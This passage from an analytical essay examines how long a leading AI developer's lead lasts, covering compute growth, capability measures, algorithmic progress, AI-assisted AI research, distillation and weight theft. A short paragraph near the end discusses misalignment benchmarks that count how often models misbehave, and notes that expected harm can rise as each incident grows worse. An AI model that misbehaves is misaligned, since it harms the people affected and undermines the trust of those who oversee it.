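How long investors keep paying depends largely on revenue. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They write that companies may cut their investment sharply if such spending does not bring in enough revenue. Earlier computing booms give this worry some support. According to Epoch AI, spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI argues that AI could escape this pattern by doing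 work that people are now paid for. Wages and other pay make up about 60 percent of American GDP, a hundred times the share that goes to computing hardware. Revenue at leading AI companies has so far grown fast enough to keep that argument plausible. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

The leading developers can expand their compute faster than the data-centre industry only by using a growing share of the industry's total, which cannot go on for long. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles within two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the world's capital expenditure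 on AI would have to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

Because returns diminish, a slowdown shortens the leader's window by more than an equal acceleration lengthens it. In the million-fold example, halving the growth factor from 3.57 shortens the window by 1.9 years, whereas doubling the factor adds only 1.1. If the leader's budget could grow only 1.7-fold a year, like the capital expenditure of the five big companies, the leader would arrive after 7.3 years and have a window of 2.8 years.

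### Chips, buildings and power

Even a developer with enough money has to wait for equipment. In late 2026 the chipmaker Intel said that shortages of packaging, memory and other components were limiting its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow* adds that the industry is still short of advanced chips and electrical capacity for data centres.

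Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the compute behind the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 before energy, chips or data set a hard limit. Over five years, that is 2.6-fold a year, about half the recent rate of fivefold. The same chapter describes growth at current rates as feasible until around 2030, which would be about a 3,000-fold increase, so the forecasts differ widely. OpenAI's plans suggest a modest slowdown. The company expects its data centres to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, Epoch AI calculates, their capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

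Building a data centre takes longer than installing the chips inside it. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Meta, by contrast, had $89.5 billion of unfinished assets on its books in late 2026, mostly data centres and related infrastructure, according to Globes.

Such delays reduce what a sudden increase in investment can achieve. Suppose the leader in the million-fold example decides to double its growth factor, but the new data centres take a year to build and its compute grows at the old rate until then. The leader then reaches its target after 4.4 years instead of 4.1, losing about a fifth of the 13 months it hoped to gain. The extra money makes no difference to any capability the leader would have reached within that first year anyway.

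### Research that more chips cannot speed up

Better algorithms also depend on research, which a leader cannot speed up simply by buying more chips. Bengio and colleagues note that it takes a long time to learn whether a new idea has improved a model. Engineering problems also grow with scale. Pilz and colleagues point out that splitting a training run across more chips creates bottlenecks that leave some chips partly idle.

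*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the limit as a formula. If AI can do a share α of the tasks in AI research (unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law) and people have to do the rest, then even unlimited effective compute cannot raise research capacity above

L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the amount of human research labour, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is hard to do without. If σ is 0.5 and half of the tasks are automated, the ceiling is four times what the human researchers could do alone.

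A leader approaches that ceiling slowly. In the standard form of such a model, AI labour equal to the human workforce doubles research capacity. Twice as much AI labour raises it to about 2.7 times the human level, and four times as much to 3.2. The ceiling rises only when AI can do more of the tasks. If AI could do nine tenths of them instead of half, the ceiling would be a hundred times the human level. Until AI can do more of the tasks, a leader that keeps doubling its research compute gets a smaller improvement each time, however quickly its budget grows.

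## Why the measure of capability decides whether the lead closes

The gap in loss between a leader and a follower with a fixed budget eventually closes, because reducible loss cannot fall below zero. Many abilities that people want or fear from AI have no such limit. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues work out which measures of capability behave like loss, and show that two developers can converge on one measure and move apart on another, even when both seem to describe the same ability.

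### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues write performance as a function P(C) of effective training compute C. The function must be smooth and must never fall as compute rises, since a developer can discard a larger model that turns out worse. Both developers start with C0, and each year the follower's compute grows by a factor a and the leader's by a larger factor b. A measure is "meek" if

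P(b^t C0) − P(a^t C0) → 0 as t → ∞

for every C0 > 0 and every b > a > 1. On such a measure, the developer with the meek budget catches up in the end. Every other measure is "mighty", which means that the gap never disappears, though it may settle at a constant size instead of growing.

Every bounded measure is meek, because the leader's and the follower's performance both approach the same highest value as their compute grows without limit. The follower gets close to that value later, but the gap between them still shrinks to zero.

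An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, or in symbols

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

This second result requires the slope of P against log log C to eventually only rise or only fall. That excludes measures whose growth alternates between speeding up and slowing down forever.

A short calculation shows why log log C is the dividing line. With the growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues, a is 3.92 and b is about 14. The natural logarithm of the leader's compute is then 2.64t + log C0, and that of the follower's is 1.37t + log C0. They differ by 1.27t, which grows every year, so a measure proportional to log C is mighty. Taking the logarithm again turns this difference into the logarithm of a ratio:

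log[(2.64t + log C0) / (1.37t + log C0)] → log(2.64 / 1.37) ≈ 0.66

The gap in log log C therefore settles at about 0.66. On any measure that grows more slowly than log log C and meets the condition, the gap shrinks to zero.

Very few useful measures grow that slowly. Raising compute a million-fold, from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09. In practice, the classification therefore nearly always depends on whether the measure has a maximum. The classification is the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but convergence takes longer.

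### Success rate and task length

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single error ruins the whole task. The model succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why small gains in accuracy can matter so much. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. One that gets 99.9 percent right has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, even though the two models would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps.

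Under the same formula, a leader and a follower converge by one measure of capability and diverge by another. Fogelson and colleagues argue that a small error rate is roughly proportional to reducible loss. The table below assumes that both developers start with an error rate of 10 percent per step, and that each developer's rate then falls in proportion to its reducible loss in the earlier example.

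| Years | Follower's success on a 10-step task | Leader's success on a 10-step task | Follower's task length at 50% success | Leader's task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 5 | 70.3% | 87.8% | 20 steps | 53 steps |
| 10 | 88.6% | 98.3% | 57 steps | 414 steps |
| 15 | 95.9% | 99.8% | 166 steps | 3,200 steps |

Between years 5 and 15, the gap in success rate shrinks from 17.5 points to 3.9, while the gap in length grows from just over 30 steps to about 3,000. Length keeps growing because the error rate is in the denominator, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

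Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the 4-billion-parameter models got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns.

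In the experiment, errors also became more frequent as the task went on, although the formula assumes a constant error rate. This was partly because a model that sees its own earlier mistakes tends to make more. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not.

The standard measure of task length for real work comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed human experts on software tasks and estimated how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After adding more long tasks, METR (2026) found the same doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

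The scaling law alone cannot explain a doubling time of seven months, which means task length grows more than threefold a year. With the exponent used here, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much effective compute, and the leader's task length would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues attribute the increase to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. The formula does not include recovery from mistakes.

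The formula also implies that a model's time horizon at 80 percent success should be about a third of its horizon at 50 percent. METR's fitted curves put it at only a fifth. One reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third.

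### Beating people and beating other engines

Chess also has two measures of skill. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability γi / (γi + γj). The more familiar Elo rating is a logarithm of this strength. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of several board games in which Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so γ grows as a power of compute.

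Suppose the best human has a strength of 1, a follower's engine 100 and the leader's engine 10,000. The follower's engine beats the human in 99 percent of games and the leader's in 99.99 percent, a difference of about one percentage point. Yet the leader's engine beats the follower's in 99 percent of games. Win rate against people cannot exceed 100 percent, so a follower can nearly match the leader on that measure, and a cheap smartphone can already defeat a world champion. A lead in strength can last as long as strength can keep rising. Gundlach and colleagues note that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play, so strength may not rise forever.

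### Which dangers spread

Some dangerous capabilities do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues list reliably helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Anyone who wants only one of these capabilities gains little from a model far above the threshold. Progress shared across developers eventually lets a fixed budget reach any fixed threshold, so these capabilities spread however much the leader spends.

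Other capabilities are useful only against an opponent who is also improving. An attacker may need to adapt to active defenders, or exploit a flaw before they can repair it. By the time a follower reaches the leader's old level, the defences have improved too, so the follower is like an old chess engine playing a new one. The leader may keep such a capability to itself for as long as its compute grows faster than the follower's.

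The same field can involve both threshold and competitive capabilities. Breaking into a program with a known, unrepaired flaw takes a fixed level of skill, while breaking into a network whose owner uses the newest model to find and repair flaws takes more skill every year. Governments should expect many developers to reach a threshold capability. With a competitive capability, the more lasting concern is what the leader might do. The theorems do not establish whether wider access helps attackers more than defenders.

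### Contests in which any edge wins

In some contests the size of the advantage doesn't matter. Suppose a government awards a contract each year to whichever model scores best on a test. After fifteen years in the table above, the follower's model succeeds 95.9 percent of the time and the leader's 99.8 percent, so the leader wins the whole contract. The leader can keep winning every year even as the gap in performance shrinks toward zero. The theorems do not cover such rewards, because who gets the reward depends on several developers' models at once and can change after a tiny change in compute.

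Chance weakens this effect, since the better model can lose any single trial. But it may take only a few trials to show which model is better. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal judge would have to see to tell, with 95 percent reliability, which of two models predicts it better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That is about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak of 0.20, and about 90 after fifteen years, when the gap is 0.03.

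The paper treats this increase as a further sign of convergence. But 90 tokens is only a short paragraph, so the leader would still win nearly every contest judged this finely. Gundlach and colleagues themselves warn that small differences in loss may matter a great deal when opponents look for situations their rivals handle badly.

### How long convergence takes

The theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity. When the two developers start level, the gap on a meek measure first grows and then falls, and this can take many years. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate it with METR's data. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, while the follower moves along the same path at 55 percent of the leader's pace. The constants in their code give these peaks in the gap in success rate:

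| Task length (human time) | Largest gap in success rate | When |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | Start of 2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | Late 2026 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | Start of 2028 |

The longer the task, the larger the gap and the later it peaks. For four-hour tasks, the gap does not fall to 5 points until about 2034. By then the follower's time horizon would be about 120 hours and the leader's more than 40,000, or about twenty years of full-time work. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts, but the curves do show that the leader can stay far ahead for a decade even on a meek measure.

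Gundlach and colleagues found a similar delay when they modelled MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The leader's advantage lasted longer if a task required several correct answers in a row.

An unbounded measure does not guarantee a permanent lead either. The leader's compute has to keep growing faster than the follower's, and that depends on the leader's revenue. Open-weight developers also differ from the follower in the theorems, because their budgets grow and they can distil stronger models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. Open models are about 4.4 months behind. Time horizon is an unbounded measure, yet if both trends continued, open models would draw level on it in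 less than a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### Choosing what to measure

Choosing a measure of capability means deciding which improvements matter. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between the leader's model and a cheap one, while the second will keep paying for the leader's.

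Even published estimates of a single gap, the one between open-weight and closed models, vary with the measure:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag for cyber capabilities.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture.
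- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

The size of the gap also depends on the hardware available to run the model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model is three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open model that fits on one server is 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points behind. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number because it hides which capabilities the open models have.

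If long tasks favour the leader, small open models should match large closed ones on short tasks and fall behind on long ones. *AgentFloor* (2026) provides some evidence of this from a test of tool use. Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, equalled or came close to GPT-5 on most levels and was clearly worse only on long tasks with lasting constraints. But GPT-5 passed just 10 percent of those long tasks, and another small open model passed 16 percent, so this is weak evidence for a lasting lead.

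An unbounded measure can also look bounded when the test has too few hard tasks. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the leader and the follower both passed that level, their scores could appear to converge merely because the test could no longer measure the gap between them.

Hours of human work are also an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A gap of many hours may overstate or understate a difference in ability. Counting doublings instead of hours would still not make the measure meek. If task length grows as a power of compute, its logarithm grows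 in proportion to log C, much faster than the log log C boundary.

The choice of measure affects safety measurements in the same way. A misalignment benchmark might record how often a model misbehaves, a bounded measure. Fogelson and colleagues point out that each instance may do more harm as models become more capable, so expected harm may be the better measure. Suppose that each year the rate of misbehaviour falls by 34 percent, like the leader's reducible loss in the earlier example, while the harm from each instance doubles. Expected harm then rises by about a third every year, even as the benchmark score approaches perfection.

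## What makes a lead last or vanish

A follower with a fixed budget advances only through shared progress, most of which comes from algorithms. A lead will last longer than the earlier formulas imply if large developers gain more from new algorithms than small developers do, or if they keep the best algorithms secret. It will end sooner if followers can copy the leader's methods or models.

### Algorithms that favour large developers

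Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where this gain came from and whether small developers get it too.

They began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They varied one component at a time and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network, the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better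 ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token raises the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a better level it needed 29 times as much. The two kinds of network follow scaling laws with different exponents, so the saving grows with the size of the training run. For a run that would have taken C operations with the old algorithm, it is proportional to

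C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the exponents are equal, every developer saves the same share. If the new algorithm has the higher exponent, the largest developer saves the most.

A change in how developers divide their compute also mattered more for larger training runs. Under an influential rule from 2020, developers put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small runs but different results for large ones.

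Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the new rule by 3.7 and everything else by only 2.6. The product is about 3,400, much closer to 22,000. At 10^16 FLOP, all these years of research may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give in a decade.

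A twentyfold saving over eleven years is about 1.3-fold a year. If algorithms improved only that fast for the $1,000 developer in the earlier example, the developer would need about 23 years instead of 10 to raise its effective compute a million-fold. The leader's window would grow from 4.9 years to nearly 18. This is an extreme case, because the developer's $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP, ten thousand times the scale at which the twentyfold figure applies.

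The extrapolation is also long for such small models, and it is sensitive to the exponent measured for LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale well. The experiments omit reasoning models and anything after 2023. Still, they show a problem with using a single rate to describe algorithmic progress. As training runs grow, a transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but it remains only twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. A follower that already uses transformers may therefore gain very little in a year, even when the measured rate looks fast.

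Large developers may also be the first to discover algorithms that help most at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, in which three improvements that work at any scale together cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.5. Scale-dependent advances such as the transformer can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019, seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models and became important only as models grew. A developer that can't afford large experiments might have discarded it.

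The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are now at the frontier. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may use hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects, and far more than most independent researchers have.

### Compute against secret methods

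A company can also be ahead because it knows something its rivals do not. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much this matters from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam, to this equation:

ln[y / (1 − y)] = β0 + β log C + δ + ν + ε

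Here y is the score corrected for guessing, C is the training compute, and the logarithm is base 10. δ is the same for all models from one period and represents shared progress. ν is the same for all models from one developer and represents that developer's "secret sauce", and ε is the remainder for each individual model.

A developer with effect ν performs as if it had used 10^(ν/β) times its actual compute. With β = 0.789, the shared-progress effect of 0.692 between early 2023 and late 2024 is equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 makes it about 61 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 makes it only 2.3 times as efficient.

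At the frontier, compute matters far more than these factors. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end of the period, used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the beginning. The added compute alone would have raised the top score by more than it actually rose, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. Methods matter much more below the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15 percent needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the beginning. With smaller developers included, the reduction is nearly 8,000-fold.

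Some of these estimates are less certain than they look. The effect for shared progress is 0.702 in the middle period and 0.692 in the last, so the entire 7.5-fold gain falls between the first two periods. Among the ten major developers alone, the gain is about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the effects, so these companies' methods may be no better than a small developer's. The compute figures for their models are also outsiders' estimates, but compute remains the main driver at the frontier when those figures are excluded.

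The two papers agree that a frontier lead needs a great deal of compute, but they separate the effects of compute and algorithms differently. Gundlach and colleagues count the extra benefit that a large run gets from a transformer as algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues give every model from a period the same algorithmic bonus whatever its size, so their equation counts any extra benefit for large runs as an effect of compute. Part of the 80 to 90 percent may therefore be algorithmic progress that only large developers could use. Mertens and colleagues checked whether β rose over time, as it should if new algorithms increasingly favoured scale, and found no significant change. That is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results, since both of the scale-dependent improvements they identify are older than the data Mertens and colleagues used.

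The two papers measure progress in small models differently. One finds slow progress when it compares the loss of models that researchers trained from scratch, and the other finds a 50-fold saving within about two years when it compares exam scores of finished products. Mertens and colleagues include high-quality data and "teacher models" in the secret sauce. A teacher model is a stronger model from which a developer's own model learns. Small models may have improved so quickly after 2022 partly because large developers had built stronger ones to learn from. If so, a small developer's progress depends on continued access to the leaders' work, and is less automatic than the term "shared progress" implies.

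### When AI speeds up AI research

The company with the strongest model can also extend its lead by using that model to help with code and experiments for the next one, months before anyone else has a model as good. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing what to pursue.

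The most detailed outside estimate of how much AI speeds up AI development comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. In its November 2026 report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

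OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures of their own, and these show much less acceleration:

| Developer | Recent pace | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since October 2025, on its own version of Epoch AI's index | Its pace before October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| OpenAI | 16.4 points a year since August 2025, on its own version of the same index | Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024 | 1.2 |
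| Google DeepMind | 0.118 points a month since April 2026, on an index of 92 tests | 0.091 points a month before | 1.3 (not statistically significant) |

The OpenAI figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The ratio compares two organisations' calculations over overlapping periods, so it is only a rough guide. OpenAI's evidence is stronger on how its researchers work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rises from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30 percent of their team's compute, which means they value the agents about as much as a 43 percent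 increase in the remaining compute. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human correction. Argon scored above the earlier trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute. However, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that at the end of November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the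 recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors. An executive's interview is weaker evidence than the report's 92 tests, but the report came out in October, before the newest models.

The three companies may really differ, but METR's figure has weaknesses. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, so their spread may explain some of the acceleration. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI.

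Doubling the pace of overall progress would require research to speed up by more than a factor of two. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is one part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to become 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double.

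Whether this lengthens a lead depends on who else speeds up. Suppose a follower is six months behind and both developers advance at the same pace. If only the leader doubles its pace, then after a year the follower will need another 18 months to reach the level the leader has attained by then. If both double their pace, the follower will need only three months, because it covers the same distance in half the time. A leader therefore gains time only from acceleration its rivals do not share, since general acceleration shortens every lag.

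Rivals can share some of a leader's advantage by paying for its public models. *My picture of the present in AI* says it is possible that most people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best models for itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an unreleased system known as Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

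Money also affects whether a lead lasts. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. The top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. A developer with little compute may be able to buy the same agents but not run them on this scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish, which would favour the biggest spenders even more.

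### How a lead leaks

Followers can use the leader's ideas once they are published. The transformer and the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data both appeared in published papers, and together they account for 88 percent of the algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Followers publish too. DeepSeek described the methods behind its efficient V3 model, and any leader with more compute could then use them on a larger scale.

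Leading companies are now more guarded. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because full disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). If other leaders also withhold details, followers will get less than the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms.

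Employees who move to a competitor bring unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed, but it is unclear how much a few people can transfer. Mertens and colleagues found that a company's most efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much out of their compute as its least efficient ones (at the 10th). Some of that gap exists because the models were built for different purposes. But if companies struggle to repeat their own best results, a departing researcher probably can't reproduce them alone.

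Releasing a model's weights gives other developers the finished model and the benefit of all the compute used to train it. They build on such models extensively. In the data Mertens and colleagues collected, 211 base models underlie 770 entries on a public ranking.

Distillation can work even when a model's developer keeps the weights private. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower still needs a capable base model and enough compute to train on the answers, but it saves much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. It can't start until the leader offers the model to customers, so its lag includes the months the leader holds the model back, plus the time it takes to collect answers and train.

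The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

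Theft of model weights could end a lead most abruptly, because a thief can take even a model that the leader has never released. With enough hardware to run the model, the thief would have its full capabilities at once and could remove its safeguards. The weights would not include the data or methods needed to train a successor, so the thief would start to fall behind again with the leader's next model. The gap might grow more slowly than before, since the thief could use the stolen model for its own research.

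### How long the measured lags are

With all these channels open, the measured lags are much shorter than budgets alone would suggest. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months for open-weight models, and ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven months for Chinese models, open or closed. The lag in the million-fold example was far longer, at 4.9 years, because that follower trained alone on a fixed budget.

A comparison of compute shows how much Chinese developers may gain from following. When two developers' effective compute grows at the same rate, the lag between them is

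ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, a ratio of about 14. Effective compute also grows about 14-fold a year at the rates that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes, so this ratio implies a lag of about one year. A lag of six to seven months would correspond to a ratio of only about four. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese lag would roughly double if Chinese developers could not follow so closely, which would also make it about a year. The two estimates may agree partly by luck, since one data centre is a poor measure of a whole country's training budget.

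Better methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. By Josephson's figures, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek achieved this despite export controls, but its most valuable techniques work best at scale, so a developer with much less compute could not have benefited from them as much.

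The estimates also depend on how researchers convert a difference in scores into months. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a follower 4.7 points behind has a lag of four months. At OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year, the same difference is a lag of less than three and a half months. The date of a comparison matters too, because new models arrive at irregular intervals. On the Artificial Analysis index, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one, but a later listing put the best Chinese model 18 points behind the best American one.

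A lag can be measured only at levels the follower has already reached, so it understates how far behind the follower is when the leader accelerates. In the earlier example, where only the leader doubles its pace, the follower after one year has just reached a level that the leader passed nine months before. An analyst would report a nine-month lag, but the follower will need 18 months to reach the leader's present level. If Anthropic alone has doubled its pace, its rivals may be further behind than published figures show.

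Unreleased models also hide part of the gap. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified. Their training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. The first was still unreleased at least three months later, when METR published its report in November. If Anthropic's best unreleased model was three months ahead of its public models, a follower six months behind the public models would have been about nine months behind Anthropic. Followers may hold models back as well, so outsiders can't just add three months to every published lag.

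## Time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads

A lag of four to seven months is short, but a leader that finds a dangerous capability early could use that time to protect everyone else. The leader would have to reach the capability first, recognise it and warn people who can act. Those people would then have to finish their defences before attackers get it too.

### From discovery to defence

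Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". They expect large developers to discover most such capabilities, with specialised models as an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. That much computing costs about $1,000 at the prices Gundlach and colleagues assume. A similarly cheap model that predicts how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone make a weapon, and a small group might build such a model before any leading company did.

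A developer can also have a dangerous model without knowing it. Unless it tests thoroughly, some abilities will become known only when many people, possibly including attackers, are already using the model. Once the developer knows, it has to share the information. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require this because companies' incentives do not always favour safety.

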